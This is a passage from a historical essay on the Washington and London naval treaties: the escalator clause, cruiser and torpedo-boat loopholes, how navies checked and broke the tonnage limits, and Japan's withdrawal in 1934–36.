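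Pratt accepted the terms because he doubted that Congress would pay for a fleet up to the 5:5:3 ratio by 1936. The United States was giving up ships it probably would not have had by then, as France had done with battleships in 1921. The Japanese government accepted the compromise on 1 April over the objections of the Naval General Staff, and this decision led to a political crisis.

### The longer holiday and the escalator clause

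The powers also extended the battleship-building holiday, which was due to end in 1931, to the end of 1936. The United States agreed to remove three old battleships from its fleet, Britain five and Japan one. This left them with 15, 15 and 9, numbers they would not have reached until 1942 under the Washington schedule.

The General Board had opposed a longer holiday because it would harm shipyards and because the whole American battle fleet would be obsolete by 1936 and need replacing at once. The new date also meant that the holiday would end on the same day as the London treaty and, if any power gave notice in time, the Washington treaty. Every navy would then have old battleships to replace, possibly with no limit on the replacements.

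France and Italy accepted the holiday, although each kept the right to build the replacements it could have started in 1927 and 1929. They also accepted a size limit on submarines, but not the ceilings in the table. France still refused Italy the equality it wanted. Britain and the United States would not give France the security guarantee it wanted in return for a smaller navy.

Britain could not safely fix its own numbers while its nearest neighbours were free to build. Article 21, the escalator clause, addressed this by letting any of the three powers raise its own limit if it thought that new construction by an outside state materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it was adding and why, but it did not need their consent. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same class. Under the Washington treaty, a threatened power could only ask for a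 conference.

The clause protected the ratios better than the totals. If Britain had answered new French cruisers with 20,000 tons of light cruisers, an increase of 10.4 percent, the United States could have added about 14,900 tons and Japan about 10,450, though the French cruisers threatened neither of them. The three navies together could have grown by more than 45,000 tons.

American officials also disagreed about what counted as a proportionate increase. The navy secretary, Charles Francis Adams, thought the United States could answer another power's extra light cruisers with heavy ones, while Pratt and Reed thought it could not. They never settled the point. The State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists the notes the three governments exchanged in 1936 on keeping tonnage under this clause and the one on transfers.

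### Heavy cruisers with lighter guns

Japan had no room left for heavy cruisers, so it turned to light ones. Japan and the United States had confirmed in an exchange of notes, printed by NavWeaps, that a power could replace a light cruiser only with another light cruiser. But the treaty set no separate size limit for light cruisers, so a light cruiser could be as large as a heavy one, up to 10,000 tons, as long as its guns were no larger than 6.1 inches.

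In 1931 Japan laid down *Mogami*, the first of four light cruisers that each had fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, far more guns than most earlier light cruisers carried. Japan declared the new ships at 8,500 tons, well below their true displacement. Its designers also planned the mountings so that twin 8-inch guns could later replace the triple turrets, and the navy made the change after the treaties had ended.

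The dispute over the yardstick had already shown why such a ship would be dangerous. At the American rates of fire, fifteen 6-inch guns could fire about 13,500 pounds of shell a minute, against 6,000 for the eight 8-inch guns of a British heavy cruiser. Crews could not keep up those rates for long, and the heavy cruiser could still fire farther. But at moderate range, the light cruiser might well have been the stronger ship.

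The United States replied with the *Brooklyn* class, which also had fifteen 6-inch guns and displaced nearly 10,000 tons. Existing American light cruisers took up about 70,500 tons of the country's allowance, which left room for seven ships of that size. The General Board had wanted large cruisers all along, so the class suited American preferences, apart from the calibre of the guns.

The change hurt Britain more. To have 50 cruisers, it had to fit 35 light ones into 192,200 tons, an average of about 5,500 tons each. It had been building ships of about 5,200 and 7,000 tons, but in 1934 it began the *Southampton* class, of about 9,100 tons with twelve 6-inch guns. Each of these used about one and two-thirds times the average tonnage. Japan had made Britain choose between having enough cruisers for its trade routes and having cruisers that could survive meeting *Mogami*.

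Unlike the cruiser race of the 1920s, this competition took place under a cap on total light cruiser tonnage. The calibre rule had failed to keep the ships small, but a navy that built larger ones had to build fewer, unless it understated their weight.

### Torpedo boats under 600 tons

Surface warships of 600 tons or less did not count towards any ceiling. The treaty also exempted ships of up to 2,000 tons, but only if they had no torpedoes, few large guns and a top speed of no more than 20 knots. It set no such conditions for the smaller ships, presumably because the negotiators thought ships that small could do little in battle.

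Japan built four *Chidori*-class torpedo boats, which it declared at a little over 500 tons each. Each carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes and could reach about 30 knots. A large Japanese destroyer of the time carried six such guns and nine tubes on about 1,700 tons, so the torpedo boats had nearly half the armament on less than a third of the weight. Much of that armament stood high above the waterline.

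One of the four, *Tomozuru*, entered service in February 1934. On 12 March she capsized in a storm off Sasebo, killing about 100 of her crew. Investigators found her top-heavy. Japan's designers had tried to put more fighting power into 600 tons than a seaworthy ship of that size could carry. The navy gave the surviving boats lighter guns, fewer torpedo tubes and more ballast, and it reviewed the stability of its other ships, including the unfinished *Mogami*. The changes added so much weight that the boats no longer qualified for the exemption.

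Italy and France also built torpedo boats of about 600 tons, but these are weaker evidence of evasion because neither country had a destroyer ceiling. The two countries may have wanted small boats for the Mediterranean anyway, or expected to accept ceilings later.

Closing each gap reduced the scope for substitution. Between the Washington and London treaties, the three largest navies laid down about 355,200 tons of 8-inch cruisers, with no ceiling on the total. After 1930, Japan's four torpedo boats and the eight of a later class had a declared total of at most 7,200 tons, under 7 percent of its destroyer allowance. But the first gap stayed open for eight years, and to close it the United States had to give Japan a larger share than in battleships. Each new rule also set another limit for designers to build up to.

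The French idea of a single ceiling on a navy's total tonnage would have prevented this kind of evasion by removing the boundaries between classes, but it would also have made each navy's future fleet hard to predict. Under a single ceiling of 367,050 tons, Japan could have built 183 submarines of 2,000 tons each, instead of the 26 that its submarine ceiling allowed. The United States and Britain wanted to know which ships they would face, so they kept separate ceilings even though these left room for evasion.

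## How compliance was checked and who broke the limits, 1922–1936

The Washington treaty created no inspectors or enforcement body, and it gave no government the right to enter another's shipyards, weigh its ships or demand proof of its figures. The London treaty of 1930 did not change this. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of arms agreements between the world wars, found no sign that the negotiators of any naval treaty had considered a control agency. Each navy relied on the others' honesty and on what its own officers could find out.

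Inspection had already been tried in Germany, where Allied officers worked after 1919 to check that the country was disarming as the Treaty of Versailles required. But Germany had lost the war and could not refuse. At Versailles the United States and Britain had argued against international controls, and only France and its allies in eastern Europe were enthusiastic about them. France had much less influence in the naval talks.

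### What the governments reported

The treaty required each government to tell the other four "promptly" which capital ships and carriers it was replacing, when it authorised the new ones and when it laid their keels. Each government also had to report every new ship's standard displacement, its length and beam at the waterline, and its average draught (the depth of the hull below the water) at that displacement. It had to report these measurements again when the ship was complete.

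This reporting duty covered very few ships in the 1920s, when *Nelson* and *Rodney* were the only battleships anyone started. The five navies laid down 45 cruisers with 8-inch guns between 1922 and 1929 and did not have to report any of them. They did have to report cruisers they built for foreign customers, because Article XVI applied to every type of warship. In the late 1920s, for example, an Italian firm built cruisers for Argentina based on a smaller version of the design for Italy's own *Trento*. Italy had to give the other powers the dimensions of the Argentine ships but not those of *Trento*.

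The London treaty, as printed by NavWeaps, extended the duty to report new ships to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A government had to tell the other signatories a ship's type, displacement, dimensions and largest gun calibre within a month of laying her down, and again within a month of completing her. It did not have to report her armour, speed or number of guns.

These reports also came too late for anyone to object before work began. Greece and Turkey did better in a 1930 protocol, each promising six months' notice before ordering or laying down a warship. The London treaty of 1936 similarly required signatories to share technical details at least four months before laying the keel.

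### Checking a ship's weight from her dimensions

A ship sinks into the water until she has pushed aside her own weight of it. Anyone who knows the size and shape of the hull below the waterline can therefore calculate her weight. A quick estimate starts with a box just large enough to hold the underwater hull:

W = L × B × T × C / 35

L, B and T are the length, beam and draught in feet, and C is the share of an L × B × T box that the hull fills. Dividing by 35 gives the weight W in tons, because 35 cubic feet of seawater weigh about one ton. For a cruiser of the period, C was roughly 0.50 to 0.55.

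The Italian heavy cruiser *Zara*, laid down in 1929, was about 589 feet long at the waterline and 67.7 feet in beam. Italy declared her at 10,000 tons. The table shows the displacement an observer would have calculated if Italy had given her draught in the treaty condition as 17 feet, and the displacement calculated from a draught of 19.5 feet.

| Draught | Slim hull (C = 0.50) | Typical hull (C = 0.52) | Full hull (C = 0.55) |
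|---|---|---|---|
| 17 feet | 9,680 tons | 10,070 tons | 10,650 tons |
| 19.5 feet | 11,110 tons | 11,550 tons | 12,220 tons |

*Zara* and her sisters really weighed between 11,300 and 11,700 tons. Italy could have hidden the excess by understating the draught by about two and a half feet, or somewhat less because a hull is widest near the waterline. Lying about length or beam was riskier, because foreigners could estimate both from photographs.

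An attaché could read the draught marks on a ship's bow in harbour and work out its weight that day. But he then had to subtract the fuel, which the treaty did not count. *Zara* could carry about 2,300 tons, and if he misjudged how full its tanks were, his error could be larger than the excess over the treaty limit he was trying to detect. Misjudging the shape of the hull could add another 500 tons or so to the error.

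Naval Gazing suggests, without giving a calculation, that a navy could hide about 30 percent excess tonnage by reporting a false draught, and that anything more would look increasingly like cheating. For *Zara*, 30 percent would have meant 13,000 tons and a draught of nearly 22 feet instead of 17, which a careful observer might well have noticed.

Naval architects could also check whether a ship's guns, armour and engines would fit into her declared weight. Japan claimed that *Mogami* carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns at 37 knots on 8,500 tons, while the American *Brooklyn* class needed nearly 10,000 tons for a similar armament and a lower speed. When naval intelligence showed the Japanese figure to the Royal Navy's chief ship designer in 1935, he reportedly replied that the Japanese were either building in cardboard or lying. This check could raise suspicion but could not prove a violation,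 because designers could find ways to save weight, as *Mogami*'s did by welding the hull and using aluminium above the deck.

### Attachés, budgets and codes

Naval attachés, officers posted to embassies, toured dockyards by invitation, read the local press and talked to shipbuilders. Munson, in *ONI and the Washington Naval Conference of 1921-1922*, reports that the U.S. Office of Naval Intelligence had shrunk to 42 people by 1920 and that poorly funded attachés supplied most of its reports. Even so, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that naval officers rarely complained that they knew too little to judge other countries' compliance.

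Britain and the United States were the easiest countries to watch. Their legislatures debated naval programmes in public, and members of Parliament questioned the Admiralty about costs, guns and even the weight it allowed for a sailor's belongings. Newspapers reported launches, and private firms built many of the ships. A ship's price could also reveal excess tonnage. At a little over £200 a ton, an extra 1,500 tons would have added some £300,000 to the cost of a British cruiser, and the Admiralty would have had to explain the increase to Parliament or hide it.

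France also debated its naval programme in parliament. Mussolini's government controlled the Italian press, but Italian warships visited foreign ports, where other navies could look at them. Japan was the hardest of the five to watch. Its Diet voted on naval budgets, but few foreign officers could read Japanese. During the 1930s the Japanese navy also let foreigners see less and less of its ships and yards.

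The only persistent American complaint concerned the Pacific islands that Japan had taken from Germany and governed under a League of Nations mandate. Japan admitted no naval observers and only a few civilians, and American officers suspected that it was building bases there. Earl Ellis, a U.S. Marine officer who travelled through the islands posing as a businessman, died in Palau in 1923. American officers had at first scorned inspection, but their suspicions about the islands gradually made them want more of it.

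The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency treats Japanese bases on the Pacific islands that Japan held under a League of Nations mandate as a breach of Article XIX. That article does not name those islands, but the mandate did forbid bases there. Historians generally date serious Japanese fortification of the islands to the last years before the Pacific war. If they are right, Japan's secrecy made it look guilty for years before it had built much there, and it would have done better to let in a few visitors.

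Codebreaking revealed more about rival governments' intentions than about their ships. American codebreakers read the Japanese government's instructions to its delegates in 1921, and British codebreakers did the same in 1930. A ship's true weight was recorded in her builders' calculations, which a navy had little reason to cable to an embassy.

The Admiralty made a naval agreement with Hitler in 1935 partly to get reliable figures for German warships. The agreement provided for a regular exchange of information, but Germany declared the battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons and built her at more than 41,000.

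### Designing around the standard ton

A navy could add weight without lying by putting it where the treaty did not count it. *Nelson* and *Rodney* had compartments along each side of the hull that the crew could fill with water to absorb part of the force of a torpedo explosion. The British left this water out of the standard displacement. Naval Gazing describes the general trick as keeping the torpedo protection dry most of the time so that it did not have to be counted.

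The treaty's definition of standard displacement left room for this because it did not mention seawater let into the hull for protection. In 1930 the powers explicitly excluded ballast water from a submarine's displacement, but they left the definition for surface ships unchanged. A designer who filled the same compartments with fuel oil would have had an even stronger case for not counting the weight, since the treaty excluded fuel.

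Layers of water 4 feet thick, 20 feet deep and 380 feet long on both sides of a battleship together weigh about 1,700 tons, so leaving them out of the displacement saved about 5 percent of the 35,000-ton limit. *Nelson*'s designers did not need all of that saving. Her standard displacement was about 33,300 tons, so she would have been close to the limit even with that much water included.

The U.S. Navy's claim to an extra 3,000 tons for each of the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* was a more doubtful case, but the navy made it openly, and other governments could have disputed it.

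Counted at 33,000 tons each, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* used 66,000 tons of the American carrier allowance of 135,000. The navy later added *Ranger* at 14,500 tons, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise* at 19,900 each, and *Wasp* at 14,700, which brought the total to 135,000. At their true weight, *Lexington* and *Saratoga* would have put the United States 6,000 tons over its ceiling. It would have had to give up *Wasp* or shrink it to about 8,700 tons, close to the size of the small Japanese carrier *Ryūjō*.

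### Ships that were heavier than declared

Other navies reported false weights. The table compares four classes with ships of the same period that were within the limits. Historians established the true weights later, and their figures are for different stages in a ship's life.

| Class and country | Laid down | Tons declared or allowed | True standard tons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trento*, Italy | 1925 | 10,000 | about 10,340 (design) | +3% |
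| *Zara*, Italy | 1929–31 | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 (as built) | +13% to +17% |
| *Mogami*, Japan | 1931–34 | 8,500 | 9,500 (design) | +12% |
| *Mogami*, after strengthening | | 8,500 | about 11,200 | +32% |
| *Littorio*, Italy (first two ships) | 1934 | 35,000 | 39,877 and 40,081 (design) | +14% to +15% |
| *Kent*, Britain | 1924–25 | 10,000 | about 9,800 | −2% |
| *Pensacola*, United States | 1926–27 | 10,000 | about 9,100 | −9% |
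| *Nelson*, Britain | 1922 | 35,000 | about 33,300 | −5% |

*Trento* was only 340 tons over the limit, so its designers might have blamed the difficulty of predicting a ship's weight from drawings. Designers who meant to comply faced the same difficulty and had to leave a margin below the limit. The Americans left too large a margin in *Pensacola* and wasted about 900 tons that could have gone into armour.

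Italy knowingly built the *Zara*-class cruisers over the treaty's 10,000-ton limit. Italian officers thought *Trento*'s armour too thin and asked for a ship with eight 8-inch guns, a speed of at least 32 knots and a belt (the strip of side armour at the waterline) 200 millimetres thick. The designers found that this could not fit into 10,000 tons. The naval command let them exceed the limit but told them to save weight where they could. The designers cut the belt to 150 millimetres, removed the torpedo tubes and used lighter machinery. The ships were still at least 1,300 tons too heavy, but they had about three times *Trento*'s armour.

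Naval Gazing calls the *Mogami* class probably the worst violators of the tonnage limit. Japan understated the design by 1,000 tons, which let it fit more ships into its total tonnage for light cruisers. The true figure of 9,500 tons was still within the limit for a single cruiser. But the ships were top-heavy, and firing trials cracked welds in their hulls. Repairs and added bulges brought them to about 11,200 tons, over the limit for a single cruiser, and slowed them by two knots. Most of the final excess therefore came from correcting an overambitious design.

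Italy's two *Littorio*-class battleships of 1934 broke two rules. Each exceeded the 35,000-ton limit for a single ship, and together they exceeded the 70,000 tons of new battleships that Italy could start before the end of 1936. Their official tonnage matched that allowance exactly, but their actual total was almost 80,000 tons.

### France's open breach

France had the same right as Italy to start 70,000 tons of battleships. It used 53,000 on *Dunkerque* and *Strasbourg*, at 26,500 tons each, which left 17,000. In October 1935 it laid down the 35,000-ton *Richelieu*, which put it 18,000 tons over the limit. It laid down a sister ship, *Jean Bart*, in December 1936, less than three weeks before the treaty ended.

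| New French battleships | Running total in tons | Over the 70,000 tons allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *Dunkerque* and *Strasbourg* | 53,000 | none |
| *Richelieu* added, 1935 | 88,000 | 18,000 |
| *Jean Bart* added, 1936 | 123,000 | 53,000 |

France hid none of this. It cited Italy's new battleships and German rearmament, and when Britain objected, it cited Britain's agreement in June 1935 to a German navy 35 percent as large as its own. Britain had made that agreement without French consent, although the Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany far less. The French reasoned that Britain, having set aside one treaty on its own, could hardly insist that France observe another.

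France may also have had a legal argument. The 70,000-ton figure depended on the London treaty's longer building holiday, and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency writes that the Washington treaty was the only mutual arms limitation France ratified between the wars. The Washington treaty alone would have let France start more tonnage in 1931. Although France broke the timetable, its new battleships stayed below its final ceiling of 175,000 tons, even with *Jean Bart*.

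### What the violations changed

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study concludes that the signatories appear to have honoured the naval treaties. This is too generous, because the *Zara* and *Littorio* classes exceeded the weight limits. The study also rejects the charge made at the Nuremberg trials that German battleships exceeded the agreed size, although *Bismarck* plainly did.

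The study also found more violations under the Treaty of Versailles, which had inspectors, than under the naval treaties, which had none. Its explanation is that governments kept promises they had negotiated and broke terms imposed on them. This is plausible, but inspectors also find violations that would otherwise stay hidden. If an inspector had weighed the *Zara* class in 1932, the naval treaties' record would have looked worse.

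Governments found it much harder to hide a whole ship than part of its weight. StrategyPage points out that the Washington treaty's lists of named ships limited the number of capital ships as well as their tonnage. A new battleship took three years or more to build, occupied a slipway hundreds of feet long and needed a crew of over a thousand. Japan built the *Yamato* class in great secrecy after the treaties had ended, but foreign navies still knew it was building battleships and were mistaken mainly about their size. None of the five signatories is known to have kept a battleship or heavy cruiser secret from the others.

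Understating ships' weights therefore gave a navy better ships but few extra ones. Japan counted its four *Mogami*-class cruisers as 34,000 tons of its allowance, enough for only three ships of 11,200 tons, so it gained about one cruiser. Counting all four at their final weight raises Japan's tonnage from 69.8 to 71.8 percent of America's across the classes that the London treaty capped. Only two of the four cruisers entered service before the limits expired.

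The United States changed the ratio more by leaving much of its own allowance unbuilt. A navy that does not want to build up to its ceiling has no reason to cheat, which may explain some of the compliance in the 1920s. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that the Washington caps only confirmed what the governments had already decided to do. Britain, for example, had told its armed forces in 1919 to budget on the assumption of no major war for ten years.

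Italy gained less from its overweight ships than one would expect from the figures. The *Littorio*s entered service in 1940, when the limits no longer mattered. The *Zara*s were among the best-protected cruisers of their time, and their armour could well have decided a duel with a legal treaty cruiser. In March 1941, however, Italy lost three of the four in one night off Cape Matapan, Greece. An aircraft torpedo had stopped *Pola*, and when *Zara* and *Fiume* came to protect it, British battleships wrecked them both at close range.

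Naval Gazing (2019) acknowledges extensive cheating but argues that it is unfair to call the treaties ineffective. This seems right for the years up to 1936. A navy that understated its cruisers' displacement by 15 or 30 percent was still far from the fleet it would have built without limits.

### Why rivals did little about it

Rivals usually learned of the excess late, if at all. The best evidence came by accident in 1936, when an explosion of aviation fuel damaged *Gorizia*, the heaviest of the *Zara* class, and forced her into Gibraltar for repairs. British dockyard staff discovered that she was far over the limit. With the ship in dock, they could see the whole shape of the hull and find out how much fuel was on board, which an attaché could not. By then *Gorizia* had been in service for more than four years.

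Britain does not seem to have raised the discovery publicly. The treaty had only months left, and the Admiralty still hoped that Italy would join the next one. A protest would also have led to an argument over *Gorizia*'s standard displacement, which was defined for a condition in which no ship ever floated, and Italy could have asked about *Lexington* and *Saratoga* in return.

The available remedies were also too severe for the violations. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a breach traditionally released the other parties from their obligations as soon as they detected it. Britain could have declared the whole treaty void because an Italian cruiser was 1,700 tons over the limit, but it would then have faced unlimited building by Japan and the United States. The same problem had weakened the Treaty of Versailles. The Allies could punish German violations by occupying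 German territory, but some of them, especially Britain, thought this too drastic for the violations, and the Allies used the power less and less.

Britain had the milder option of raising its own cruiser limit under the escalator clause, because Italy was not bound by the London ceilings. But the United States and Japan could then have raised their limits too, and Britain would have had to pay for the extra ships. It was cheaper to respond to the strength that navies could see. Britain and the United States had already done this with *Mogami*, building larger light cruisers in response to its fifteen guns without needing to know how much it weighed.

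## Why Japan left, 1930–1936

Japan ended the Washington limits lawfully, by giving notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936. The day before, Davis, the chief American negotiator at that year's naval talks in London, had advised his government not to attack Japan for "doing something she has a legal right to do" (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). Japanese governments had accepted limits in 1922 and 1930 over the protests of senior naval officers. By 1934 those officers controlled the navy's policy, and the government adopted their demands.

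### The Treaty Faction and the Fleet Faction

Historians divide the Japanese navy's leaders in these years into two informal groups. The Treaty Faction inherited the ideas of Katō Tomosaburō, who died in 1923. Its members mostly held posts in the Navy Ministry, which prepared the budget and dealt with the cabinet. They saw the ratio chiefly as a limit on the United States. Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, reportedly said that 5:5:3 suited him because the treaty restricted the other parties. If the United States could afford ten battleships for every three that Japan could, a ratio of five to three halved the fleet the United States could build without reducing Japan's.

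Yamamoto did not always act on this view. As a naval adviser in London in 1930 he argued against the compromise on cruisers, and in 1934 he presented Japan's demand for equality.

Katō Kanji led the Fleet Faction, which was strongest in the Naval General Staff (the body that planned for war) and among commanders at sea. They believed the ratio left Japan with too few ships to defeat an American fleet crossing the Pacific, so the navy had to make up the difference with training. As commander of the main fleet, Katō drilled it hard in night attacks. In August 1927 two cruisers and two destroyers collided in the dark during one of these exercises, and about 120 men died. In 1930 the second commander after Katō complained that the fleet was always exercising because it lacked ships, and he blamed "desk officers" in the ministry. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) also finds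 that the growing opposition to limits was strongest in the General Staff.

The factions disagreed mainly about what the United States would do without a treaty. The ratio protected Japan if the United States would otherwise build as much as it could afford, but it restrained only Japan if Congress would refuse to pay for a large fleet anyway.

### Who could approve a naval limit

The London treaty of 1930 turned this disagreement into a constitutional crisis. Japan's 1889 constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy in one article and the power to fix their size in another. By custom, the chiefs of staff advised him on command without going through the cabinet. The cabinet claimed the right to advise him on the size of the forces, which affected the budget and foreign policy. The constitution did not make clear whose advice he should follow on a treaty that limited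 the fleet.

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi held that the cabinet could decide. Although a civilian, he was also running the Navy Ministry, because the navy minister, Admiral Takarabe Takeshi, was negotiating in London. On 1 April his cabinet accepted the compromise. Katō Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, wanted to put his objections to the emperor first, but court officials delayed his audience until the next day. Katō and the main opposition party, the Seiyūkai, accused the government of infringing the emperor's right of supreme command.

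Katō gave up his post in June. He expected to go onto the reserve list, but the navy made him a military councillor, and he kept some influence over the treaty's approval. The government won over the navy's senior councillors by promising money for aircraft and for ships within the treaty's limits. The Privy Council, a body of elder advisers who reviewed treaties, approved ratification on 1 October.

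Six weeks later an ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station. He never fully recovered, resigned in April 1931 and died that August. He had obtained almost the full 70 percent the navy demanded, but that had not satisfied his opponents. No later Japanese government overruled the navy on limits.

### Manchuria and the removal of the treaty officers

In September 1931 Japanese army officers blew up a short stretch of railway near Mukden in Manchuria, blamed Chinese soldiers and began to occupy the region without the cabinet's approval. The occupation broke the Nine-Power Treaty, in which Japan and eight other states had promised in February 1922 to respect China's independence and territory. The United States refused to recognise the conquest, and in 1933 Japan announced it was leaving the League of Nations.

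The occupation strengthened the Fleet Faction's case. Katō Tomosaburō had accepted 60 percent on the assumption that Japan would avoid war with the United States through diplomacy. That assumption was less safe now that the army was making foreign policy by force, and Japanese admirals could more easily imagine an American fleet coming to reverse the occupation.

The navy also had a rival in the army. In *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934), Grew reported the Dutch minister's opinion that the navy wanted to emulate the army's deeds and might even seize Guam. Grew thought a seizure unlikely, but he no longer trusted the Japanese government to restrain its armed forces.

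Opponents of the treaties used violence. In February 1932 a nationalist killed Inoue Junnosuke, Hamaguchi's finance minister, and on 15 May young naval officers helped kill the prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi. Inukai had led the Seiyūkai when it attacked Hamaguchi over supreme command. Time's *Japan All Honorable Men* reports that a student with a dagger in his sleeve later came to the door of Takarabe, whom most naval officers considered a traitor for negotiating the London treaty.

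The Fleet Faction won inside the navy through appointments and regulations. Prince Fushimi Hiroyasu, a member of the imperial family who sympathised with the faction, became chief of staff in 1932. New regulations in 1933 gave the General Staff the leading role in deciding the fleet's size, which settled the 1930 dispute in the staff's favour. In 1933 and 1934 the navy minister, Ōsumi Mineo, retired the best-known treaty supporters. They included Yamanashi Katsunoshin, the vice minister who had helped Hamaguchi get the London treaty accepted, and Hori Teikichi, a close friend of Yamamoto. Several of the retired officers had served in Britain or the United States.

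The navy also tried to sway public opinion. *Return to great power competition*, a history of this campaign, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after 1930 and tried to regain it from mid-1933 by issuing many booklets and pamphlets. Civilians joined the campaign too, and in *Statement on Washington Naval Treaty* (1934), a copy of which is on Wikimedia Commons, the Imperial Bar Association urged the government to end the treaty.

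### The demand for a common upper limit

In July 1934 Okada Keisuke became prime minister. He was a retired admiral who had helped persuade the navy to accept the London treaty, but his government adopted the Fleet Faction's programme within two months. According to The World War II Multimedia Database's *American and Japanese Delegates to the Preliminary Talks*, Japan's delegates presented it to the Americans in London on 24 October. They wanted a "common upper limit", a single ceiling on total tonnage for every power, and cuts to "offensive" ships, especially battleships and carriers.

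The Japanese hoped for a limit low enough that even Japan would have to make some cuts. Their negotiators named no figure. A common limit of 350,000 tons for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, for example, would have cut Britain's allowance under the London treaty by 191,700 tons, the United States' by 176,200 and Japan's by 17,050.

Japan argued that every country should be strong enough to defend itself and too weak to attack. Under the Japanese navy's own 1.5 rule, two equal fleets could not attack each other across the Pacific. Its proposed ban on offensive ships would also have helped Japan, because the United States needed battleships and carriers to fight across an ocean, while Japan relied more on submarines and destroyers. Davis answered in January 1936 that any type of ship could be offensive or defensive, depending on its use.

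His main objection was that equal navies would not give equal security. Britain and the United States had to guard more than one ocean, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. If Britain left half its ships in Europe, an equal Japanese fleet would be twice as strong as the British ships in Asia, and an attacker needed only 1.5 times the defender's strength. Britain would then have trouble protecting Hong Kong or Malaya, let alone Australia. In reply, the United States proposed cutting every navy by the same proportion, which would have preserved the ratios.

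China had the most immediate reason to worry about Japan gaining naval equality. Time reported that the Chinese minister in London said it would "give wings to the tiger".

A common limit would presumably also have given France and Italy the same right as Japan to build up to it. According to Papers Past, the Irish delegate at the conference that followed observed that his country would, in theory, have that right too.

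British negotiators tried to give Japan equality in principle without a fleet of equal size. They suggested a preamble recognising every power's right to equality, followed by building programmes that would roughly keep the existing ratios. The World War II Multimedia Database gives tentative figures for 1937 to 1942, though it cites no document for them.

| New ships, 1937–42 | Britain | Japan |
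|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 6 | 2 |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 0 |
| Heavy cruisers | 0 | 0 |
| Light cruisers | 131,000 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Destroyers | 37,500 tons | 60,000 tons |
| Submarines | 17,500 tons | 60,000 tons |

Japan would have built nearly as much new tonnage as Britain in light cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined (180,000 tons to 186,000), but far less in large ships. Assuming 35,000 tons for each capital ship and 27,000 for each carrier, its whole programme would have come to 250,000 tons, 56 percent of Britain's. Yamamoto and Ambassador Matsudaira refused to take responsibility for the Japanese figures, but agreed that both sides would take them home. The Americans objected to negotiating a replacement treaty while Japan was threatening to leave the existing one, and the talks closed at their insistence on 19 December.

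### The notice and the walkout

On the day the talks closed, the Privy Council approved ending the treaty; JACAR's *Abolition notification of the Naval arms limitation treaty* (1934) lists the resolution. According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *To Be Renounced* (1934), senior naval officers rejoiced and radioed the news to squadron commanders and Yamamoto. Japan had wanted all the powers to give notice together so that it would not appear to be breaking up the system alone, but none of the others agreed.

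The notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), is one sentence long and gives no reason. Saito, the ambassador in Washington, gave Japan's reasons in a separate note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. He wrote that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels", and that it had no intention of enlarging its navy for its own sake.

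Japan delivered the notice two days before the last date on which it could still end the treaty in 1936. Delivering it a month late would have extended the limits by only a month, so the hurry had more to do with domestic politics than with shipbuilding.

The treaty required a conference within a year, and the five powers met in London on 9 December 1935. In Tokyo, the Foreign Ministry wanted to keep arguing for the common upper limit and win over foreign opinion. The navy wanted to leave at once, according to a Japanese newspaper quoted in the Ashburton Guardian's *Japan Remaining* (1936). The American ambassador judged that the two ministries disagreed about tactics but shared the same objectives, according to the summaries in the State Department's *List of Papers*. On 13 January the foreign minister, Hirota Kōki, claimed to have prevented an immediate withdrawal. The government had told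 its delegates to propose the common upper limit once more and leave if the others rejected it, and they did both on 15 January.

A Japanese spokesman blamed the withdrawal on the other delegations' refusal to concede equality, and a headline in *Japan Withdraws* (Papers Past) repeated the assurance that Japan would not start a building race. The news caused little alarm because, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders were convinced they would win such a race.

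### American building below the limits

By mid-1933, Japan had nearly filled its treaty allowance, while the United States had left much of its own unbuilt.

| Mid-1933 | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers in service | 10 of 18 allowed | 12 of 12 allowed |
| Carriers in service | about 78,000 of 135,000 tons | about 69,000 of 81,000 tons |
| New destroyers completed since 1922 | none | more than 40 |

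An often-repeated estimate puts the American navy of 1933 at about 65 percent of treaty strength and the Japanese navy at about 95 percent. The estimate can be right only if it leaves out old ships, since the United States still had far more wartime destroyers than the treaty allowed it to keep. If Japan's ceilings were 60 to 70 percent of America's, these figures imply that its modern fleet was 88 to 102 percent the size of the American one. Japan had therefore come close to equality in modern tonnage despite its lower limits. The United States still led in battleships, and it could build many of its missing ships in two or three years.

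President Franklin Roosevelt began to close the gap in June 1933, soon after he took office, by assigning $238 million of public works money to 32 new warships. In March 1934 Congress passed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised the navy to build up to the treaty limits in every class and to replace ships as they grew too old. This meant about 100 ships over roughly eight years. Congress still had to vote the money each year, so a later Congress could withhold it. The naval journalist Hector Bywater, quoted in Papers Past's *The Withdrawal*, expected the act to give the United States the world's greatest navy by 1942.

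The treaty would now restrict Japan more each year, because Japan had already built all the heavy cruisers it was allowed, while the United States could still add eight. The Fleet Faction had wanted to leave long before Congress passed the act, but the act made the faction's warning easier to believe.

In September 1934 Hirota told Neville, an American diplomat, that Japan had "no intention whatever" of building a navy equal to Britain's or America's, according to *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State*. He suggested that no power should increase the total tonnage it had on 1 January 1937. The offer seems less generous than it sounds, because a freeze on that date would have stopped the American programme about halfway and left Japan with a better ratio than any treaty had given it.

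Japan's choice depended on what it expected the United States to do:

| If the United States | and Japan stays in the treaty | and Japan leaves |
|---|---|---|
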